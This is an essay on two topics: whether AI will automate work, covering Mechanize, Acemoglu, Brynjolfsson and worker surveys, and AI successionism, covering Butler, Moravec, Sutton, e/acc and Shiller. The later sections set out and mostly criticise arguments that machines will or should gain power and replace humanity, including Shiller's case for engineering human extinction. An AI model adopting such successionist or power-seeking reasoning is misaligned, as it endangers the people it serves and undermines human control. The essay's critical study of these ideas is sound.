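Most companies avoid saying that they want to replace workers, but the start-up Mechanize describes its aim as "the full automation of the economy". Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that choosing between AI that automates whole jobs and AI that assists people is a "false choice". They think someone will inevitably build the first kind, so the only real choice is whether to speed this up.

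Their evidence comes from the history of technology. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, but both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, and officials to collect taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever is around to make them.

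They also argue that a technology is harder to stop when nothing can replace it. The United States could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but nothing substitutes for nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. They compare AI to nuclear weapons because a country that refused it would fall far behind. Human cloning seems to them a real exception, because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage.

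One argument that AI would replace workers, and not just help them, uses the example of cleaning rooms. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there.

The cases of simultaneous discovery are good evidence that no single inventor is essential, but weaker evidence that a society can't refuse an invention, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. The failed restrictions that Barnett and colleagues mention, such as those on printing presses and encryption software, are more relevant. But presses and software were easy to hide or copy, whereas training the largest AI models takes computers that cost billions. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects the idea that technology determines our future and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies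 before others.

Mechanize's founders concede that delay may be possible. That is a large concession, because a government could use an extra ten years to decide who will own the machines and how everyone else will live.

If others will automate the economy anyway, the founders could have left it to them, so inevitability doesn't explain why they started the company, either. Their reason for hurrying has to come from their claim that full automation would be good for people, bringing abundance, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They may well believe this. But the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and even investors who didn't share the founders' hopes would have a reason to pay those engineers, since they might capture money that now goes to wages.

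### Jobs lost and jobs created

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo think of production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automating a task displaces the people who used to do it. It also lowers costs, so firms can expand or customers have money left over for other things, which raises demand for workers in the tasks that people still do.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and an employer replaces them with a machine that does the same work for $95. The worker loses $100 a day, and the saving that could create demand for other workers is only $5. If the machine costs $10 instead, the worker loses the same amount, but the saving is $90, eighteen times as much. Workers as a group therefore have more to fear from a mediocre machine, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology, than from an excellent one.

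This is only reassuring if people do the other work. A machine that washes dishes cheaply leaves restaurants with money to hire cooks. But an AGI that outperforms people at most paid work could also cook, given a robot body, and much of the extra demand would then go to more machines. The usual reason for not worrying about automation is therefore weakest for the kind of AI that Mechanize wants.

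In the past, new kinds of work also replaced much of the work that machines took over. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this the main reason automation has not driven labour's share of income towards zero. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. Labour's share is higher in North America (60.5%) than in northern Africa (43.4%), although North America is much more automated.

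But new work can come late, or go to different people. When British factories took over weaving in the early nineteenth century, weavers' earnings fell by two thirds. In American manufacturing, the share of value produced that went to workers fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Automation after 1980 mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often needed far more education. AGI could make this worse, because it might be able to do the new jobs as soon as they appear.

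### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) warns that people who build and buy AI are too keen on imitating human abilities. The name refers to Turing's imitation game. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a person used to do, from augmentation, in which it helps people do things they couldn't do before. When machines augment workers, employers still need the workers, who can insist on a share of what they produce. Workers replaced by machines lose that bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines, and he calls this a trap because people without power have no way to change the arrangement.

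Brynjolfsson thinks that three groups have reasons to overdo automation. Researchers find human abilities convenient targets because they already know that these abilities are possible and useful. Managers usually spend more on labour than on anything else, and they can fairly easily swap in a machine for one task and measure the saving. Politicians have written tax laws that favour machines. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. A company with a thousand employees also generates payroll and income taxes that an equally profitable company with no employees doesn't. An industry could therefore end up replacing people even if no one in it intended to.

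He also argues that automation is less valuable than it looks. Suppose the craftsman Daedalus had built machines that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but still clay pots, horse-drawn carts and terrible medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Augmentation can also increase employment. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines needed more pilots.

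This is a good argument against robots that only copy existing jobs, but it is much weaker against AGI. Daedalus's machines never invent anything, but an AGI could presumably do research and might have discovered antibiotics. Mechanize's founders expect full automation to produce many new products as well as cheaper old ones. Brynjolfsson's point about power is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the machines were very good at inventing things.

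### Could AI assist people instead?

In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement, organised by Brynjolfsson and three other economists, that called for policies and institutions to make AI complement human abilities. It had more than 200 initial signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes Acemoglu, one of the signatories, as saying that the current focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

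Acemoglu and colleagues blame this focus partly on profit and partly on an ideology in computer science that treats AGI as the highest goal. They illustrate the alternative with three imaginary tools for maintaining aircraft. The first directs the work so closely that untrained people can do it, so airlines stop paying for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone knows how to do yet. Only the third is clearly good for workers in general, since even the second may hurt experienced mechanics by helping beginners compete with them.

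They also think that AI is better suited to assisting people than to replacing them. A tool that works alone has to be right almost every time, especially in work like surgery. A stethoscope is useful even though it sometimes misleads, because the doctor can also use their own judgment.

Mechanize's founders would say that this stage is temporary. They agree that AI will assist people at first, but only because its abilities are still limited. The argument from reliability depends on those limits, so it weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes.

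Acemoglu doubts that AGI is near, and Fortune (2026) reports his view that huge productivity gains from automation would need something close to AGI. If he is right, companies that aim for full automation may mostly end up with the $95 machine. Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda* calls this kind of outcome, in which AI displaces workers without transforming the economy, "the worst of all possible worlds". If Mechanize's founders are right, the machines will be cheap and excellent, and this complaint will largely disappear. But the problem of bargaining power will then become more serious, because employers will need people less and less.

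The economist Joshua Gans complains in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" is, even after reading a paper on the subject. One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. Schneider Electric built an assistant that reportedly halved the average time its engineers took to complete a maintenance report. If customers want the same number of reports as before, the company needs only half as many engineers to write them, but if cheaper reports lead customers to order twice as many, it still needs all of them. The same program could assist people in one market and replace them in another, whatever its designers intended.

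John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objects to having governments steer AI at all. According to Axios, he wrote that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and that governments want to act before they know what they are doing. Governments are unlikely to predict which tools will create jobs. But a tax code that favours machines over employees already steers the technology, and governments could even up the rates without predicting anything.

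### Who would have to share?

In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that full automation would probably make wages collapse, possibly below what people need to survive. They still expect most people to be much richer, with income from investments and government payments. They call a tenfold increase in output "very conservative", and say that if American tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

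Barnett and colleagues offer several reasons to expect governments to share the wealth. When machines made farms and factories more productive, families stopped needing their children's wages, and countries banned child labour and built schools. Social spending in developed countries has risen from less than a tenth of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%. Rich people presumably wanted to stop this increase but couldn't. Qatar's citizens live very well although migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, and Barnett and colleagues think AI could similarly support all of humanity.

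The $150,000 depends on tax revenue growing as fast as output. As Brynjolfsson's two companies show, governments now collect much of their revenue by taxing people's pay, and pay would have collapsed. Governments would have to raise far more from the owners of the machines, who would by then be much richer and have more to lose.

A more basic problem is that redistribution grew while employers and governments still needed workers. Workers could strike, and a government that ruined them would ruin its own economy. Children and pensioners have less power, but most of them have relatives who work, and most workers expect to become pensioners. In a fully automated economy, a strike wouldn't stop production. Brynjolfsson points out that people living on redistributed income would struggle to prevent a change that left them with little or nothing. He compares this with free trade, where economists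 proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the deal.

People in democracies could still vote, and that might be enough to protect them. A majority that lived on public payments would have a very strong reason to defend those payments, and the cost would be small compared with total output. But voters could no longer also rely on strikes or on having skills that employers need. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers the possibility that AGI would concentrate the economy so much that democratic institutions broke down. The paper treats this outcome as extreme but unlikely, and suggests that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

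Qatar also shows how much depends on citizenship. Its citizens can live comfortably off other people's work because the state gives most benefits only to them. Barnett and colleagues think the risk of poverty is small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but most people are not citizens of one. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose her job to a machine owned in California, and she has no vote on how the United States spends its taxes.

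People who want to free others from work therefore have a strong reason to settle how the income from the machines will be divided before the machines replace workers, for instance by giving everyone a share in the companies that own them. Workers can bargain for that now, while the economy still needs them. People who just want the money now paid in wages don't have this reason to wait.

### What workers want from AI

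American workers seem to want AI to take over parts of their jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 of them in 104 occupations, conducted between January and May 2025. It covered 844 computer-based tasks. Each worker first talked about their job in a recorded interview. After considering how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task for them completely.

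The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Strong opinions were uncommon. About 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks. One respondent in that field wanted AI to make their workflow less tedious, but added "No content creation".

Workers who were at least moderately in favour of automating a task most often said, in 69% of cases, that it would free up time for high-value work. This assumes that they keep their jobs and still do the high-value work themselves. A bookkeeper who wants AI to process invoices so that she can spend more time advising clients isn't asking for an AI that advises clients too. Workers also rated one task at a time, so the ratings don't show how many would give up their whole job if they kept getting paid.

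Shao and colleagues also report that an equal partnership between worker and AI was the most commonly desired arrangement in 47 of the 104 occupations. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who would gladly hand over a task, but doesn't trust AI to do it properly, might give the same answer as someone who enjoys the work. Among the 28% of workers who expressed negative feelings about AI in the interviews, 45% mentioned its accuracy or reliability, while 23% mentioned losing their jobs. So some of the apparent wish for partnership could fade as AI improves.

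Using AI at work doesn't necessarily reassure people about their jobs. In a 2024 survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 42% of those who used AI at work expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't.

### What companies are doing

Employers' stated plans lean towards replacement. According to an MIT Sloan article on the 2026 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, much of today's corporate AI adoption aims at automation, meaning doing existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people. Only the last of these aims necessarily means fewer jobs. Schneider Electric's assistant made reports faster to produce, for example, but its effect on employment depends on how many reports customers want. To tell replacement from assistance, researchers would have to compare hiring and pay at companies that adopted AI with those at similar companies that didn't.

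Start-ups give a better idea of where investors expect to make money. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, with the tasks in their survey. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the tasks workers wanted to hand over and those they wanted to keep. If founders were mainly trying to relieve people of work they dislike, we would expect them to favour the tasks workers wanted to hand over.

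Most of the matched tasks were in software development and business analysis. Programmers are expensive, which fits the idea that the attraction is the money spent on wages. But programming is also the work that founders of software companies know best, and they can often check quickly whether a program runs.

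## Does evolution call for machines to succeed us?

Some people want machines to replace humanity, not just human workers. This view, called successionism, holds that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Some successionists argue that machine minds could be worth more than ours. Others argue that machines are the next stage of evolution, or of the universe, and that we should accept them or even help them along. Machines may turn out to be the next stage, but that wouldn't show that we should accept or help them.

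### Successors, mind-children and stepping stones

The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would succeed humans, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. It treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed plants and animals. They had developed from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal had changed. In his account, usefulness to people took the place of natural selection, and he thought watches might one day drive clocks extinct. Since people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

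Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably be better off, because machines would need them for feeding, repair and construction, and so would treat them kindly. He noticed that this argument depended on machines being unable to reproduce by themselves, which would no longer be true of an AGI that could run factories. Horses are not a reassuring example either, since their number in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work.

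Butler ended by calling for "war to the death" against machines and urging his readers to destroy every one. It is hard to tell how serious he was, since he signed the letter "Cellarius" and joked about a "fertile union between two steam engines". The letter was the second of several he wrote to the newspaper about Darwin's theory, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018). According to *darwin among machines redux* (2017), he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, which many readers took as mockery of Darwin, though he denied it. Whether or not Butler was joking, someone can accept the whole forecast and want to prevent it.

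Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding us. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) described learning as "a faster kind of evolution", which stores its results in the connections between brain cells instead of in DNA. Culture passes those results from person to person. Once robots can do everything people do, including building better robots, Moravec expected them to carry on our cultural evolution without us, so that our DNA "will find itself out of a job". On this view, robots would be our heirs because they inherit our culture. But much of that culture, such as love songs and recipes, is about being human, and a machine could store all of it without having any use for it.

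Moravec's later paper, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), describes a gentler handover. He expected robots to reason as well as people between 2030 and 2040. Taxes on robot companies would then support everyone, and the pension age would fall "towards birth", lower than the 18 that Mechanize's founders suggest. People would keep the vote, and engineers would build robots that enjoyed serving them. Anyone who wanted to become a machine without limits would receive a severance payment, but would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth.

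In space, however, machines would redesign themselves with no human voters to restrain them, and "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". Moravec thought those that fell behind their neighbours would probably be eaten. He hoped that robots still bound by human law would defend the Earth, but he also expected the wild ones in space to develop faster, so it is not clear why humanity's retirement would last. A reputation for decency may help machines trade with one another, as he argued, but retired humans would have little to trade.

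Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, reached a similar conclusion by considering medicine. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) answers the question in its title with "Yes, but they will be our children." Minsky noted that surgeons already replace worn-out organs, and he expected them to replace the parts of the brain as well, until people had turned themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and preferred Moravec's phrase "mind-children".

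The word "children" covers two different futures. In one, a woman replaces her failing brain piece by piece and survives, if Minsky is right about what makes her the same person. In the other, a company builds a separate machine that takes her place. Someone who hopes for the first has no obvious reason to want the second. Human children also replace parents who would have died anyway, whereas machines could displace people who would otherwise have gone on having children.

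Minsky also argued that we owe our minds to all the creatures that took part in evolution, and that our job is to see that their work does not end in "meaningless waste". But those creatures weren't working towards anything, and if we do owe them something, ordinary human descendants could presumably repay it. Minsky admitted that his audiences were not keen on the future he described. In informal polls, at least three quarters of them seemed to think people already lived too long. He found this "rather worrisome" and suspected that they secretly felt they didn't deserve longer lives.

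In a 2012 talk quoted in *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, advised his audience to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone" on the universe's path towards greater complexity, and to be content with that role. Someone could accept this and still want the next step to come in ten thousand years. It also isn't obvious that complexity is worth having for its own sake, since a tax code can get more complex without getting better.

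### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, whose hope of creating or becoming more intelligent beings came up earlier, has set out the forecast most precisely. He won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview published as *Richard Sutton*, that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" was inevitable. He gave four steps:

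1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. Each is plausible, but Sutton called them "clear and sure to happen", which is a much stronger claim. Someone who is 90% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion.

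Without a common authority, it would be hard to ban superintelligence permanently. But countries can agree to restrict one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, for example, although cheap substitutes made that easier. The largest AI systems also cost so much that, for now, only a few companies and countries would have to agree. Sutton's best reply is that a ban would have to hold forever, because a single lapse could be enough for succession to happen.

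Researchers will probably work out intelligence eventually, because brains are physical objects that people can study and imitate, but the timing is uncertain. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton had put the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. He also thinks large language models are a dead end. A later arrival wouldn't refute him, but it would give people more time to influence what happens next.

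Stopping at the human level would be difficult, since even a machine with human abilities could be faster than people and easy to copy. Governments might step in if such a machine did something alarming enough, but to succeed everywhere they would need the kind of cooperation that Sutton doubts.

The claim about power is the most doubtful. The cleverest people don't usually run governments or own the most land, because votes, laws and inheritance matter too. But the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be more like the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees have no say in what happens to their forests. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 panel where Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That seems too generous to humans, who probably helped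 to wipe out the mammoths. Machines could also take control without exterminating anyone.

A better objection is that a machine able to gain power may not want it. Moravec expected engineers to build robots that were superior to people and happy to serve them. Sutton could answer that if a few machines among many seek resources, those few will end up with most of the resources. This is probably true if nobody stops them, so the claim about power also depends on the claim that nobody is in control.

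Sutton's conclusion covers augmented humans as well as machines. If our great-grandchildren had implants that made them far cleverer than we are, that would count as succession, but few people would call it the end of humanity. His argument could therefore be sound even if machines never replaced us.

The claim that machines will succeed us is only a forecast, and it doesn't show that we should help them do so. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but that is no reason to hasten it. Sutton recognises the difference between predicting succession and favouring it. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and he made a separate case for welcoming it.

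### Should we be proud of our successors?

Sutton argues that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, because people have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years. He also asks us to take "the point of view of the universe". Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for instance, can have an intelligent child without being able to explain intelligence. Now people are designing machines that will be able to design other machines. Sutton calls this one of the four great stages of the universe. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

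The order of the stages doesn't show that each is better than the last. Astronomers expect a later stage in which the stars burn out, and people don't see that as a reason for pride. Sutton presumably values design because a mind that understands how it works can improve itself. That may be a good reason, but it would be just as good if the universe had produced designed things before living ones.

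We may also not understand our successors as well as Sutton suggests, since nobody can fully explain even today's neural networks. The AI he prefers would learn continually from its own experience, so its character would depend heavily on what happened to it after it left the laboratory. Its makers might be able to influence that character but not specify it in advance.

Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because Nazis were human too and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments anyway, though that is an odd reason to accept having even less. He also said he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel pointed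 out that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what change the Bolsheviks would bring before supporting them.

In his 2023 talk, Sutton argued that it was arrogant to assume human goals are the best ones. According to Rifat, he suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens than like tools, and hoped they could cooperate with people with different goals. But citizens live alongside one another, so this argument supports sharing the world with machines without showing that they should inherit it.

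When Patel compared AI to children whom we try to teach good values, Sutton added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this "a very important point". This is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable. People who don't want successors can refuse them only by limiting what others build, and Sutton opposes such limits. BetaKit reports that his examples of "centralized control", which he thinks fear is driving, included calls to pause AI, align it with people's goals or restrict its computing power. His supporters could rightly say that a ban would be imposed on those who want to build successors, but the builders would lose a project, while the people whom the successors displaced could lose almost everything.

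Sutton told the same audience that he spends his days programming AI algorithms and that philosophy is just a hobby. So succession may not be his main reason for working on AI, even though he is one of the best-known successionists.

### Does physics favour intelligence?

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, want developers to build advanced AI as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in 2023. He bases his argument on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

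Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or fuel. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe is gradually using it up. Verdon holds that matter tends to organise itself in ways that use it up faster. Living things do this better than rocks, and intelligent beings do it better still, because they can find energy that others can't reach, such as oil deep underground. He concludes that nature favours intelligence and that we should help it grow. Human beings have no special place in this argument, since a machine that captured more energy would serve the purpose at least as well.

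Some serious physics lies behind this. Physicists such as Jeremy England have studied how matter with an outside source of energy can settle into arrangements that absorb and release more of it. Their work builds on a formula that compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process produces, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Processes that use up a lot of free energy therefore rarely run in reverse.

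But the formula only compares a process with its own reverse. It shows that a burnt log is very unlikely to turn back into wood, but it doesn't show whether the log was likely to burn in the first place. To show that nature generally favours whatever uses energy fastest, Verdon needs further assumptions, and physicists disagree about how widely these hold.

Intelligence would not obviously win such a contest. The human body gives off several thousand times as much heat per kilogram as the Sun, which fits Verdon's picture. But a log that burns in an hour gives off roughly three thousand times as much per kilogram as the human body. Verdon could reply that a fire dies when its fuel runs out, while intelligent beings look for more. But intelligent beings can also decide that they have enough.

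Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that we should do what nature tends to do. Bodies decay and houses fall down in accordance with the second law of thermodynamics too, and we resist this with medicine and repairs. And if intelligence spreads by physical law, it shouldn't need a movement to support it.

Verdon's defenders can make a more practical argument, that societies that refuse to grow may lose out to those that keep growing, so people who want their values to last need their society to grow. They can add that economic growth has lengthened lives and reduced poverty, often in ways nobody planned, which is a reason to trust unplanned growth more than the people who want to control it.

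This is a much better argument than the one from entropy, but it doesn't support replacing humanity. Competition gives people a reason to stay strong enough to protect what they care about. If they let machines replace their children to keep up with their rivals, they have lost what they were protecting. Similarly, the history of growth is encouraging because people benefited from it, so it doesn't support growth that leaves them out. Many of e/acc's followers may just want better technology and fewer rules, which they can argue for without a theory of the universe.

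### Is the hope of succession a religion?

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers were unhappy with a world of weak bodies and death, expected a new world to replace it soon, and hoped to live there in a perfected form.

Moravec's own religious language supports the comparison. A passage from *Mind Children*, reproduced alongside Rasmus's review of the book, calls the future "postbiological or even supernatural". In 1994 Moravec described humanity's retirement as "paradise with plumbing" and wrote that people who wanted to eat from the tree of knowledge would have to leave. He may have been writing playfully, as Butler probably was. Verdon himself has used the word "meta-religion".

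These forecasts could still be true even though they resemble religion. Unlike most prophets, Moravec gave dates and computing speeds, so by 2040 anyone will be able to check whether he was right. Many secular movements also promise a better world. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it.

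The comparison is more useful for explaining why succession appeals to people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people find AI's progress and risks painful to think about, so they are drawn to ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This seems plausible, especially for someone who both builds AI and fears it. But one could just as easily claim that people dismiss the risks of AI because they find that comforting, and neither explanation is evidence of how large the risks are.

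### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements, which they call TESCREAL after their initials:

- Transhumanism aims to improve human abilities and lengthen life with technology.
- Extropianism looks forward to settling space and to creating, or becoming, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- Singularitarianism expects people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
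- Cosmism is very similar to extropianism.
- Rationalism, in this sense, is a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and make decisions better.
- Effective altruism tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism treats our effects on the distant future as one of the most important considerations in ethics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres. They argue that the values behind much of the drive for AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which sought to improve the population by controlling who had children. The main link is transhumanism, a word popularised in 1957 by the biologist Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which relied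 on selective breeding, from a second, which looks to newer technology. They claim that the old racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people are still widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

Critics reply that a view's origins don't refute it. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who developed many of the standard methods of statistics, and medical researchers are right to keep using those methods. To show that the history still matters, Gebru and Torres need to find the eugenicists' assumptions in today's arguments. They have a reasonable case against successionists who rank beings by intelligence and conclude that the most intelligent should inherit the world. Eugenicists reasoned about people in much the same way, but this reasoning would be bad even if they had never used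 it.

They also argue, in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that nobody can properly test a system as poorly defined as AGI for safety. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is supposed to do. The lack of a clear definition to test against is a serious problem for AGI developers, wherever their ideas come from.

Brennan also complains that Torres treats the seven movements as a package. Torres and Gebru include both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in it, although Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that people will die if AI is delayed. In an article described by DAIR, Torres plays down a similar disagreement between effective altruists and e/acc, arguing that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share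 some unusual assumptions, for instance that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. But these assumptions can't explain why Andreessen wants to build AGI now while Yudkowsky wants to stop it.

Most people who build AI may not hold such views. Brennan notes that many of them have never heard of these ideologies, and few of the projects in GCRI's surveys stated transhumanist goals. But this doesn't fully answer the thesis, because a few founders could set a direction that thousands of employees follow for other reasons. Globaia writes in its notes on the paper that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper is about the ideas driving the race.

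Some evidence points to such influence among leading figures in AI. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One* reports that in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that perhaps we could make superhuman machine intelligence "a descendent of humanity". He listed this among several hopes, so it doesn't show that he founded the company for this purpose. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page once called digital life a "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

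Futurism also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has the impression that few people want AI to take over from us but that those who do hold very influential positions. The idea still attracts organised interest. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", where one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Even a founder who disagreed with Carson would still need engineers and investors, most of whom presumably want something more ordinary, such as interesting work or a good return.

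## Would a world of machine minds be better than a human one?

Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" at a party because Musk wanted to protect humanity from digital minds. A speciesist favours their own species without good reason, as a racist favours their own race. The physicist Max Tegmark described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), where he wrote that Page thought it would be wrong to hold digital minds back.

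Accounts differ on when this happened. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, dates it to 2017, but that date may come from the publication of Tegmark's book. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, and the New York Times, also in 2023, places it at his 2015 party. They may have argued more than once. Page did not comment to the Wall Street Journal, so we know his side mostly from other people, including Musk, who has told the story to explain why he helped found OpenAI.

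Page's accusation is fair only if being human gives us no good reason to prefer humans. The moral argument for replacing humanity is stronger than the successionist appeals to evolution, inevitability or physics discussed in the previous section.

### The argument for replacement

The argument has four steps:

1. The world is valuable because of the experiences and achievements in it, whatever species has them.
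2. Machines could have more of these than people do, or better ones.
3. Other things being equal, we should prefer the more valuable world.
4. So we should prefer a world in which such machines had replaced us.

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a careful version of this argument. He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we could fairly easily leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, desires we can't satisfy, and bodies that decay. The second assumption is a big one, since developers can't simply specify the character of today's neural networks.

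Shiller supports his moral premise with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit to ourselves. This still seems wrong even though our choice would affect who is born, so the people who suffered might owe their existence to it. Shiller argues that if we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, we should also be willing to make a small sacrifice to make it much better. When a choice determines who will exist, harming future people can only mean choosing a worse-off group over a better-off one, and it is hard to see why that would be wrong unless choosing the better-off group were good.

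Human lives are far from ideal, and we use land, energy and materials that could support other beings. Shiller concludes that once we can design beings that have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He calls replacing ourselves the "good and decent" thing to do, but doesn't say that refusing would be wrong. He accepts that readers may treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

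Shiller's most vulnerable assumption seems to be that the last humans would lose little. He thinks they could live comfortably, with one another and their artificial offspring for company. But many people care about what happens after they die. Someone who had spent her life teaching a language or building up a town's hospital would lose a great deal if nobody were left to speak the language or use the hospital, even if she died peacefully at ninety.

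Some people object that our imperfections give life its depth. Shiller replies that machines could have imperfections too, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us just the right amount of misery. Others suggest improving human beings instead. He thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that evolved for survival rather than happiness. Even perfected humans would need food and space.

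### How much better could machine lives be?

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. They describe several ways a digital mind could be one:

- It could be cheap to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.
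- It could think thousands of times faster than a person, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.
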